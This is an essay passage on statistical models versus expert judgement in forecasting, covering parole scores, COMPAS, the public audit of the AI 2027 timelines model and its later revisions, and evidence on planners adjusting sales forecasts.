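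These results are a reason to hesitate before dismissing an expert's stated reasons. But the participants were choosing a home according to their own preferences, and the researchers had told them at the start to notice how they chose. A parole officer estimates a fact about someone else, and may not be asked for an explanation until months later. The accuracy of participants' explanations also ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and no trait that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it, including how insightful people thought they were, so an auditor would have no easy way to tell which experts' explanations to believe.

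### What written reasons reveal

A written explanation can be useful even if it poorly describes how the forecaster arrived at the number, as long as explanations for good forecasts differ from those for bad ones. Karvetski and colleagues tested this on 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project, half of them 35 words or shorter. The language model GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases or relying on gut feeling. A formula then combined the scores to predict how accurate the forecast was compared with the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts by other people. For forecasters, the predicted outcome was their average accuracy over a season.

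Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the number fitted the explanation, and when the explanation was factual and concrete and addressed timing. They tended to be less accurate when the explanation relied on gut feeling or vague generalities, oversimplified the question, gave evidence for only one side, or expressed extreme confidence. Of the explanations, 77% discussed causes but only 19% used statistical reasoning. Over a season, one of the clearest signs of a less accurate forecaster was a habit of analysing each question on its own without asking how similar cases had turned out.

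These are the correlations with accuracy. In two of the samples, other forecasters had also rated the explanations:

| Explanations | What predicted accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | Reasoning patterns | .19 | .51 |
| Full sample | Older text-analysis software | .06 | .39 |
| Rated sample, final season | Reasoning patterns | .23 | .50 |
| Rated sample, final season | People's ratings | .07 | .40 |
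| New study, 2025 questions | Reasoning patterns | .16 | .46 |
| New study, 2025 questions | People's ratings | .19 | .33 |

A correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so an explanation is a weak guide to whether a single forecast will turn out well. Luck limits how well any measure can predict this, and the forecaster's past accuracy predicted it no better. The patterns were most useful for spotting bad forecasts. Among the one-ninth of forecasts with the worst explanations, Brier scores were 0.13 worse than the crowd's. The gap shrank to 0.04 by the top of the lowest third and barely changed above that.

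In the final-season sample, readers gave longer explanations higher ratings (the square root of word count correlated .62 with the rating), but length had essentially no relation to accuracy. Extreme confidence was the clearest sign of a bad forecast after accounting for the other patterns, yet it had almost no effect on the ratings. Readers also disagreed with one another, and two people's ratings of the same explanations correlated only .33 on average.

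The comparison between GPT-4o and the readers was not quite fair, because GPT-4o received both the probability and the explanation, while the final-season readers received only the explanation. GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of the questions from 2011 to 2015. That was not possible in the 2025 study, whose questions closed long after the model's training data ended, and there the readers did slightly better on single forecasts. The formula's advantage is therefore better supported for judging forecasters than for judging individual forecasts.

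None of this proves that writing a better explanation improves a forecast. People randomly assigned to training in the tournament wrote more factual and statistical explanations, as one would expect if those habits help, but the training may have improved their forecasts in other ways.

### Secret formulas and models too large to follow

The audit of the parole score depended on a published formula with four numbers. Many models that affect people's lives have no such published formula. The company behind COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, keeps its calculation secret. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described how Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who had been denied parole, found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score. He couldn't show how much the mistake affected the score because he didn't know the weights.

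A secret model loses most of its advantage in openness, though outsiders can still compare its scores with outcomes, as they can with an expert's forecasts. They can also fit a formula to the scores, as Slovic did with the stockbrokers, but the owner can reply that the real formula is different. Secrecy probably doesn't make COMPAS more accurate. In the same 2018 study that tested untrained people, Dressel and Farid found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.

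A model can also be hard to inspect because of its size. With a simple points score, a critic can dispute whether being under 25 should count for 15 points or 5. A neural network may have millions of weights, and publishing them all would not give a critic a comparable term to dispute. An auditor could still rerun the network, correct its inputs, change them one at a time, test it on new cases and refit it.

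The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions rarely need to accept this loss, because models simple enough to read are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful cues such as age and criminal record. One of her examples, a list of three rules using only age, sex and previous offences, was as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 medical studies in 2019 and found that, in the comparisons least open to bias, machine-learning methods were no more accurate than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. More complicated formulas also added little accuracy in the meta-analysis of 136 studies.

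People who can read a model can also find mistakes that its accuracy figures don't show. In the 1990s, researchers predicting deaths from pneumonia found that one of their methods had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but using the rule to send these patients home would have been dangerous. The researchers could see the problem because the rule was written out. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

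However, no short formula comes close to large networks at recognising images or speech, or at reading ordinary text. Even with the reasoning patterns supplied as cues, Karvetski and colleagues raised the correlation for single forecasts from .19 to .22 by replacing their weighted sum with a large set of decision trees. Both correlations are low, but the trees explained about a third more of the variation. Rudin's argument therefore holds best for forecasts like those used in parole and admissions, where someone has already turned the evidence into a few meaningful numbers.

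### Judgement inside the numbers

A model's makers can hide their own judgement in how they turn evidence into numbers, often without meaning to. Under the parole score, a prisoner one day short of 25 counts as 15 points riskier than the same person a day later. The score also counts convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Burgess made such choices when he sorted men into "social types".

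The formula that Karvetski and colleagues used has the same weakness. Anyone can read its weights, but a language model, GPT-4o, scores the cues in each explanation. When a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the explanations, the two agreed 82% of the time on whether a cue was present. When GPT-4o scored each cue separately instead of all 60 together, only 60% of its scores stayed the same. A critic can dispute the weight on "extreme confidence" but can't trace why GPT-4o found it in a particular explanation. This hidden judgement weakens the claim that a model is objective more than the claim that others can challenge it, as long as the makers publish how they defined and scored each cue.

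A published formula may also be one of many that were tried, with the failures left unreported. Suppose a researcher tries 20 worthless formulas on 100 cases. The best of them will typically show a correlation of about .19 by luck alone, and a reader who sees only that one can't tell that it was luck. Such luck can't explain the .19 that Karvetski and colleagues found, because with 55,463 explanations the best of 20 worthless formulas would reach only about .01. They had also registered their main comparison in advance, although the later comparisons with people's ratings were exploratory. When a small study reports one successful formula and no record of the others, testing it on new cases is a better way to find out whether it works than inspecting its weights, however closely.

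Even a formula built in good faith can look more precise than it is. In the new cases, 8 of the 20 people with the highest scores reoffended, which a report might print as "40%". With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. That range allows only for chance, and would be too narrow if policing or the job market changed. A board that sees prisoners at 49% and 51% as different kinds of prisoner is relying on precision the score doesn't have. The officer's estimate of 55% is no more precise, but people may be quicker to remember that it is an opinion.

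## A public dispute over an explicit model: when will AI automate coding?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceed human ability. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, supported it with several forecasts, including one from an explicit model of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match human ability generally, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

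The group published the model's code, so anyone could rerun the forecast and change its inputs, as the auditor did with the parole score. In June, titotal did this at great length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The critic, a computational physicist, claimed no expertise in AI but knew how to check a simulation.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The model had two methods, and most of the dispute concerned the simpler one. It starts from a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. An 80% horizon of one hour means that the AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour. The forecast then took four steps:

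1. Set the current 80% horizon at 15 minutes.
2. Assume that it doubles in 4.5 months, and then either keeps doubling at that rate or takes 10% less time for each further doubling.
3. Choose the horizon that would amount to a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, chose ten years. The other, Nikola Jurkovic, chose a month and a half.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap, then shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

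The program repeated this many times, drawing its inputs from ranges around the best guesses. The forecasters gave a weight of 40% to 45% to the version with shrinking doubling times, and about the same to the version with steady doubling.

The write-up described the shrinking version in one sentence, without an equation, so titotal worked one out. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less than the one before, then n doublings take

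T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T₀/α. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of doublings after t months:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) ÷ ln(1 − α)

After 36 months, αt/T₀ is 0.8, so the number of doublings, n, is ln(0.2) ÷ ln(0.9), or about 15.3. Doubling 15 minutes that many times gives a horizon of about 9,900 hours, or five years of full-time work. If every doubling took the same time, there would have been only eight by then, and the horizon would be 64 hours.

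| Months from the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 219 hours | 19 billion hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The formula is meaningless beyond 45 months. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number, −2542 − 11372i.

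The limit of 45 months doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting value in the group's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Under the equation, starting 60 billion times lower requires about 36 extra doublings, but on the 10% curve these delay the crossing of Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months, so even this absurd change matters little.

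As titotal acknowledged, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while. The program also stopped using the curve once it reached the threshold. The more serious problem is that the approaching limit strongly affects dates well before it. Lifland's threshold for what a superhuman coder must be able to do is 80 times Jurkovic's. The two thresholds are 28 months apart with steady doubling but less than eight months apart with the 10% reduction, so the shape of the curve removes most of the disagreement's effect on the forecast dates.

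### The choice of 10%

The program varied T₀, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but fixed α at 10% in every run. The authors gave no reason for that figure. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach each threshold with other values of α, before the adjustments in the fourth step. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold |
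|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 |

Changing the reduction from 5% to 15% makes Lifland's date almost two years earlier, so leaving α fixed made the forecast look more certain than it was.

The authors gave several arguments for expecting doublings to speed up, and titotal examined each. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. Shorter delays would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months since 2019. But the recent figure came from few data points, and METR had warned that the speedup might be a one-time boost. A third was that going from tasks of a week to tasks of a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. That matches the 10%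 figure, because each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but nobody had measured whether it was true.

The audit also found places where the write-up misdescribed the code. When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, its results matched the past poorly, both for time horizons and for how much AI had been speeding up research. The authors had not run this check before publishing.

### The reply and the corrections

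The AI Futures Project had offered rewards for finding mistakes. It paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and later in 2025 published a long reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The largest error titotal found was a bug in how the code filled in AI's contribution to research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Fixing this bug alone made the median forecast about nine months later. The bug also explained much of the model's poor fit to the past.

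The fixes, along with Johnson's corrections and a few of the group's own, moved the time-horizon method's median forecast, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group also added uncertainty about α and conceded that it had combined the parts of its second method badly.

The authors agreed that their original reasoning about the shape of the curve had been underdeveloped, but after more thought they decided they should have given accelerating growth more weight, not less. Their main argument starts from the definition of a time horizon, which measures a task's length by the time a human needs. By that definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite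 amount of computing power, growth must at some point be faster than that.

Some of the authors' opponents think of a horizon as measuring a task's inherent difficulty, such as its number of steps. On that definition there may always be harder tasks, and the argument fails. The authors' definition is closer to METR's, which is based on how long people take. But the argument supports only some acceleration at some point. It does not show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or that the acceleration has begun. The authors agreed with titotal that many curves fit the past data.

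They also disagreed about whether such a model is worth publishing. According to titotal, a model should have a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to existing data before anyone uses it to make decisions, and this one had neither. The critic declined to offer an alternative, saying that a precise forecast would only encourage overconfidence. The group replied that people can't avoid decisions that depend on the answer. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is relying on a guess about what lawyers will be doing in ten years, even if they never put a number on it. The group wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone." Publishing also let readers see where the estimates came from and let critics improve them.

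The second reason is convincing, because the critics did improve the model. If the group had published only a median of August 2027, nobody could have found the nine-month bug. But the critique also gives reason to worry about how people use such models. Nearly a million people visited the group's website within weeks of the launch, and few can have known that one unexplained 10% had such a large effect on the date. Publishing the code made it possible to find errors, but finding them took someone with the right skills and a lot of spare time.

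### The replacement model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model still uses METR's trend to date this milestone, but it also simulates the supply of computing power and researchers, and the effect of AI on the pace of research. Users can enter their own values on a website and choose whether the horizon's growth is steady, accelerating or slowing.

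The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. Its developers attributed this more to better modelling, especially of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, than to new evidence about AI. They also warned that only some of the inputs came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses.

Their published forecasts have moved a good deal since then:

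| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

These are the authors' overall opinions, reached by adjusting the model's output. In December, for example, Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet.

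AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons for each change: new METR data, a shorter current doubling time (four months for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, instead of 5.5), and a lower threshold. Kokotajlo had required an 80% horizon of three years for an automated coder, but he lowered this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. The threshold rests on a personal impression, but readers can see it and calculate its effect on the forecast.

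By August the authors were describing the time-horizon method much as their critics had. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did, and that assumptions about acceleration could lead to "vastly different predictions." They therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

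A simplified version of the uplift method has only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up factor minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028. The present speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees had reported a factor of four, while an earlier METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from a factor of four would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 would push it back to spring 2030.

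All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share most of the same model and the same people chose the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project said its forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but might still have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

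### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace all of a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given this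 milestone, which is harder than automating coding, a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The authors made the new forecast partly by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. The median date in those futures was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors also tried to find out why their model had been so wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

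The 1.7 is imprecise. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Given this uncertainty, the strong disagreement with the forecast may be partly due to error in the 1.7 itself. Outsiders also can't check the figure properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The model's most influential input now rests largely on confidential data, although its code is still public.

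Critics responded within two weeks, and because the model has named stages, they could say which step they disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted METR's report as evidence about automating AI research but not about the next step, from superhuman researchers to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may depend on collecting data in other fields, which METR did not study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

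Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, re-examined the time horizon using new data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 110 times as long as the one on real work inside either company. How much time that gap represents depends on the curve. A factor of 110 is just under seven doublings. At a steady four months each, real work is more than two years behind the scenario, but on the 10% curve the last seven doublings before Lifland's threshold take only about nine months. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than office work, so some of the gap reflects what each horizon measures and not how fast AI is improving.

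Lifland and Kokotajlo's own scoring of their predictions is more favourable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found in February that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. The result depends on the choice of predictions and the averaging method.

### What the dispute settled

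Nobody now disputes that the 10% curve reaches infinity after 45 months, that the code had a bug that changed the forecast by nine months, or that α needed a range. The two sides disagreed about almost everything else, but they could agree on these points because anyone could check them by calculation. The audit could not establish whether the growth of time horizons is accelerating, and the two sides were further apart on that question after the exchange. It also could not establish how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or how far to trust a model with so many guesses in it.

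The forecasts have now returned to roughly the original date, but this doesn't show that the original model was right. The bug was a mistake whatever happens in 2027, and the new forecast relies mainly on evidence that did not exist in 2025. The corrections were still useful, because a forecaster who had kept the uncorrected model could not have told whether later surprises came from real events or from errors in the code.

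### Tracing an error to its source

An older model can now be audited against some of the outcomes. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her "biological anchors" model gave a median of 2050, which now looks late to most people in the field.

In retrospectives, the main suspected source of the error is one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years. The research group Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000.

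Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which built on Cotra's, has a similar history. It originally gave a date of about 2040. When the AI Futures Project updated it for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms, the median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Such corrections are possible only because Cotra and Davidson wrote down their assumptions. But the corrections assume that the comparison with the brain is sound, and that comparison can support very different dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 to predict it by 2040. Correcting one input can make a model's date look right even if its underlying idea is wrong.

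An explicit model can also reveal inconsistencies in a person's beliefs. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates how much computing power would be enough to train an AI whose long written work nobody could distinguish from a human's. It combines this estimate with assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms to give a date. When forecasters supplied their own values for these inputs, the model gave earlier dates than they had stated directly.

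The comparison doesn't show which dates were better. The forecasters may have failed to think through what their own numbers implied, or they may have reasonably expected obstacles that the model leaves out. Kokotajlo faced the opposite conflict in December 2025. His intuition was that automated coders were less than five years away, but the model predicted a longer wait. He mostly went with the model, and by August 2026 his forecast had moved back to November 2027.

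### How judgement did on the same subject

People forecasting AI by judgement have often underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the length of software tasks that the best AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra suspected that progress had recently sped up and raised the median to 24. Within two months, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra's adjustment to the trend was apparently in the right direction and too small.

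In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked a much wider set of forecasts, covering the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments, were furthest off. AI specialists came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, and he predicted that AI models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. They had reached 94% by September.

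The superforecasters' result is a reason not to assume that skill on geopolitical questions carries over to a field changing this fast. It is weaker evidence about which group will do best next time, because one surprise may account for many of the misses. Revenue and test scores rose partly because AI improved faster than expected, much as the end of the Soviet Union made many political forecasts wrong at once. Company leaders may have come closest because they knew more about unreleased models, or because they habitually predict rapid progress and progress was rapid this time.

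## When an expert should override the model

Meehl thought formulas combined evidence better than experts did, but he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a table of past Fridays puts the chance for this Friday at 90%. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should put the chance near zero, because the table doesn't account for injuries.

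Few facts are as decisive as a broken leg. A 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema means odds of nine to one. Suppose the professor looks tired twice as often before a Friday at home as before a Friday at the cinema. Seeing that the professor looks tired changes the odds to nine to two, or an 82% chance, so the cinema is still the best guess. To bring the chance below 50%, a sign must be more than nine times as common before a Friday at home. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but most of what experts notice about a case probably doesn't.

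We can tell whether an expert's overrides help by counting how many of the overridden cases the expert got right and how many the model would have. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an expert overrides it in 20 of the 100, of which the model would have got 14 right. The overrides improve accuracy only if the expert gets more than 14 right. If the expert gets 17 right, the total rises to 73, but if the expert gets 11 right, it falls to 67.

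The expert will agree with the model in some of the 20 cases, so only the forecasts the expert changes matter. If the outcome is yes or no, changing a forecast means reversing it, which gains a hit if the model was wrong and loses one if it was right. To beat the model, the expert therefore has to find cases in which a model that is usually right is wrong more than half the time.

A short record isn't enough to tell whether someone has this ability. An expert who is right in 70% of such cases, no better than the model, would still get at least 16 out of 20 right about one time in four.

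### Why scoring by averages favours statistics

Meehl's answer to an expert who says "this one is different" was to check how often the expert is right when saying so. Recht argues that once both sides accept this kind of scoring, statistical rules win "almost by definition". The argument has four steps:

1. The forecaster may use only the recorded data, so two people with the same data must get the same forecast.
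2. Sort everyone into groups with identical data. The overall score is then the average of the groups' scores, weighted by size.
3. Within a group, the score depends only on the forecast, the scoring rule and the share of people to whom the event happens. The best forecast therefore depends only on that share and the scoring rule.
4. Nobody knows the share in advance, but the share among similar people in the past is a reasonable estimate if the future resembles the past.

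With the Brier score, the best forecast is the share itself. If a fraction q of the group experiences the event and everyone gets the forecast p, the group's score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them break parole. Forecasting 30% for each prisoner scores 0.21, forecasting 20% scores 0.22, and forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

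The first three steps are sound, but they describe the best possible rule, which nobody has. A real rule must estimate the share from past cases. With only ten past prisoners in the group, random variation in the estimate raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.231. An experienced parole officer whose guess is ten percentage points off would score 0.22 and beat the rule. The rule needs more than 21 past prisoners with exactly the same record to do better than the officer.

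Real groups are often much smaller than that. Burgess's 21 factors, each scored zero or one, allow about 2.1 million possible records, far more than the number of men he studied. He dealt with this by adding up the points, which treats all men with the same total as equally risky. Such shortcuts often work well, but Recht's argument doesn't guarantee that they will, because it concerns the true rate for each exact record. Experiments are still needed to find out whether a fitted formula beats a person, and economists' inflation forecasts have beaten many formulas.

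The argument also doesn't cover the broken leg, because the observer knows something that isn't in the table. Suppose an officer can pick out ten of the 100 prisoners, nine of whom will break parole. Forecasting 90% for those ten and 23% for the rest gives a score of 0.17, better than any single forecast for all 100. Under Meehl's ground rules, the formula should include the officer's observation too, which is possible if observations of that kind are common enough to record. A broken leg is too rare, because no table will contain enough Fridays on which the professor had one.

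### Outdated models and lost discretion

Recht regards the assumption in his fourth step, that the future resembles the past, as the most worrying weakness of statistical prediction in practice. Populations change faster than people update their formulas. Technology companies constantly refit their prediction systems for this reason, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years.

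If the violation rate in the group of prisoners falls from 30% to 15%, the old forecast of 30% scores 0.15, while an officer who has noticed the change and says 20% scores a better 0.13. But an officer who overrides the model only for prisoners who make a good impression would leave most of the error in place. All the forecasts are too high, so the remedy is to lower them all, as Ohlin did each year with the Illinois parole table. When an expert senses that the model has been wrong a lot lately, it is more useful to refit the model than to change one forecast.

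Recht also warns that people who constantly defer to software lose their expertise, tire of entering data or become complacent. Overrides depend on somebody paying enough attention to notice the broken leg.

Recht's last concern is discretion. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. These are good reasons not to let a formula make the decision, but they don't justify changing the forecast. A judge can accept that a prisoner has a 40% chance of reoffending and still grant release because the prisoner has a sick child to look after, without hiding that reason by lowering the forecast to 20%.

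### What happens when people adjust a forecast

*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes an early test by Melton, in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 college freshmen. A formula with two cues had a smaller average error than the counsellors, who had just interviewed each student for about an hour. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the evidence for this was borderline. But the weaker counsellors predicted as well as the good ones when they could use the formula.

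Companies provide far more data, because many adjust statistical sales forecasts every month. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study, covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Three were manufacturers, of food, medicines and cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. In each company, software projected a product's sales from its past sales. Planners then met colleagues from departments such as marketing and production, and changed the forecast if they expected something unusual, such as a promotion.

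An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the errors before and after these changes, as a percentage of actual sales:

| Adjustment | Number | Median error | Mean error | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 20% → 18% | 29% → 40% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 21% → 16% | 47% → 27% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 21% → 43% | 32% → 65% | 51% |
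| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 25% → 21% | 41% → 29% | 21% |

Downward adjustments improved accuracy at both kinds of company. Upward adjustments at the manufacturers slightly reduced the median error but raised the mean error, because some adjustments were far too large. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) attribute these to optimism. Planners who expect a promotion to raise sales tend to share their marketing colleagues' enthusiasm.

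Measuring errors as a percentage of actual sales makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. A forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but a forecast of 300 when only 100 units sell is wrong by 200%. Mistaken upward adjustments therefore raise the mean error more than mistaken downward ones.

The retailer's results are also weaker evidence against its planners than they seem. The planners called their figures forecasts, but they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. Such a figure will usually be higher than actual sales. The software was also a weak benchmark, since assuming that sales would equal the latest sales figure gave a smaller average error than either the software or the planners.

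Larger adjustments did better than small ones. This table divides them at the median size and shows how often they were in the right direction:

| | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

The manufacturers' small upward adjustments improved accuracy not much more than half the time. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Small changes were often just tinkering. The food company's planners changed 91% of their forecasts, and it is hard to believe they had decisive information missing from the model for that many.

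The manufacturers' adjustments lowered the mean error by 3.6 percentage points overall. Fildes and Goodwin write that banning upward adjustments would have raised this gain to more than 20 points. That figure appears to be the average gain on the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers adjusted, the gain would be about nine points, still more than twice what they achieved. But a complete ban would also stop planners from allowing for a promotion that will increase sales.

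Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm than downward ones, and large downward adjustments worked best. The study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. A statistical correction for the planners' usual bias made the adjusted forecasts more accurate.

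Economists have a better record than sales planners at adjusting model forecasts. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared forecasts from the same economic models with and without the forecasters' adjustments. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions. Economists may do better because they adjust a few closely watched figures, while a sales planner may have to review hundreds of products in a meeting.

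### Mixing the two forecasts

A company can also use its managers' knowledge without asking them when to override the model, by averaging the manager's forecast and the model's forecast in every case. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested such combinations in five business forecasting situations. The combination beat both the model and the manager every time. On average it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone, a 16% improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 56% to 65%. They recommended a simple rule of weighting the two forecasts equally.

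Averaging works because the two forecasts often err in different directions. If the model predicts sales of 600, the manager predicts 700 and the company sells 640, the average of 650 is closer than either. If sales are 560, both forecasts are too high and the average is worse than the model's. How often each happens depends on how accurate the manager is and how far the two share the same errors. The next table gives the typical error of a half-and-half mix, divided by the model's own typical error, assuming that neither forecast is biased:

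| Manager's typical error | Errors unrelated | Errors correlate .5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 0.71 | 0.87 |
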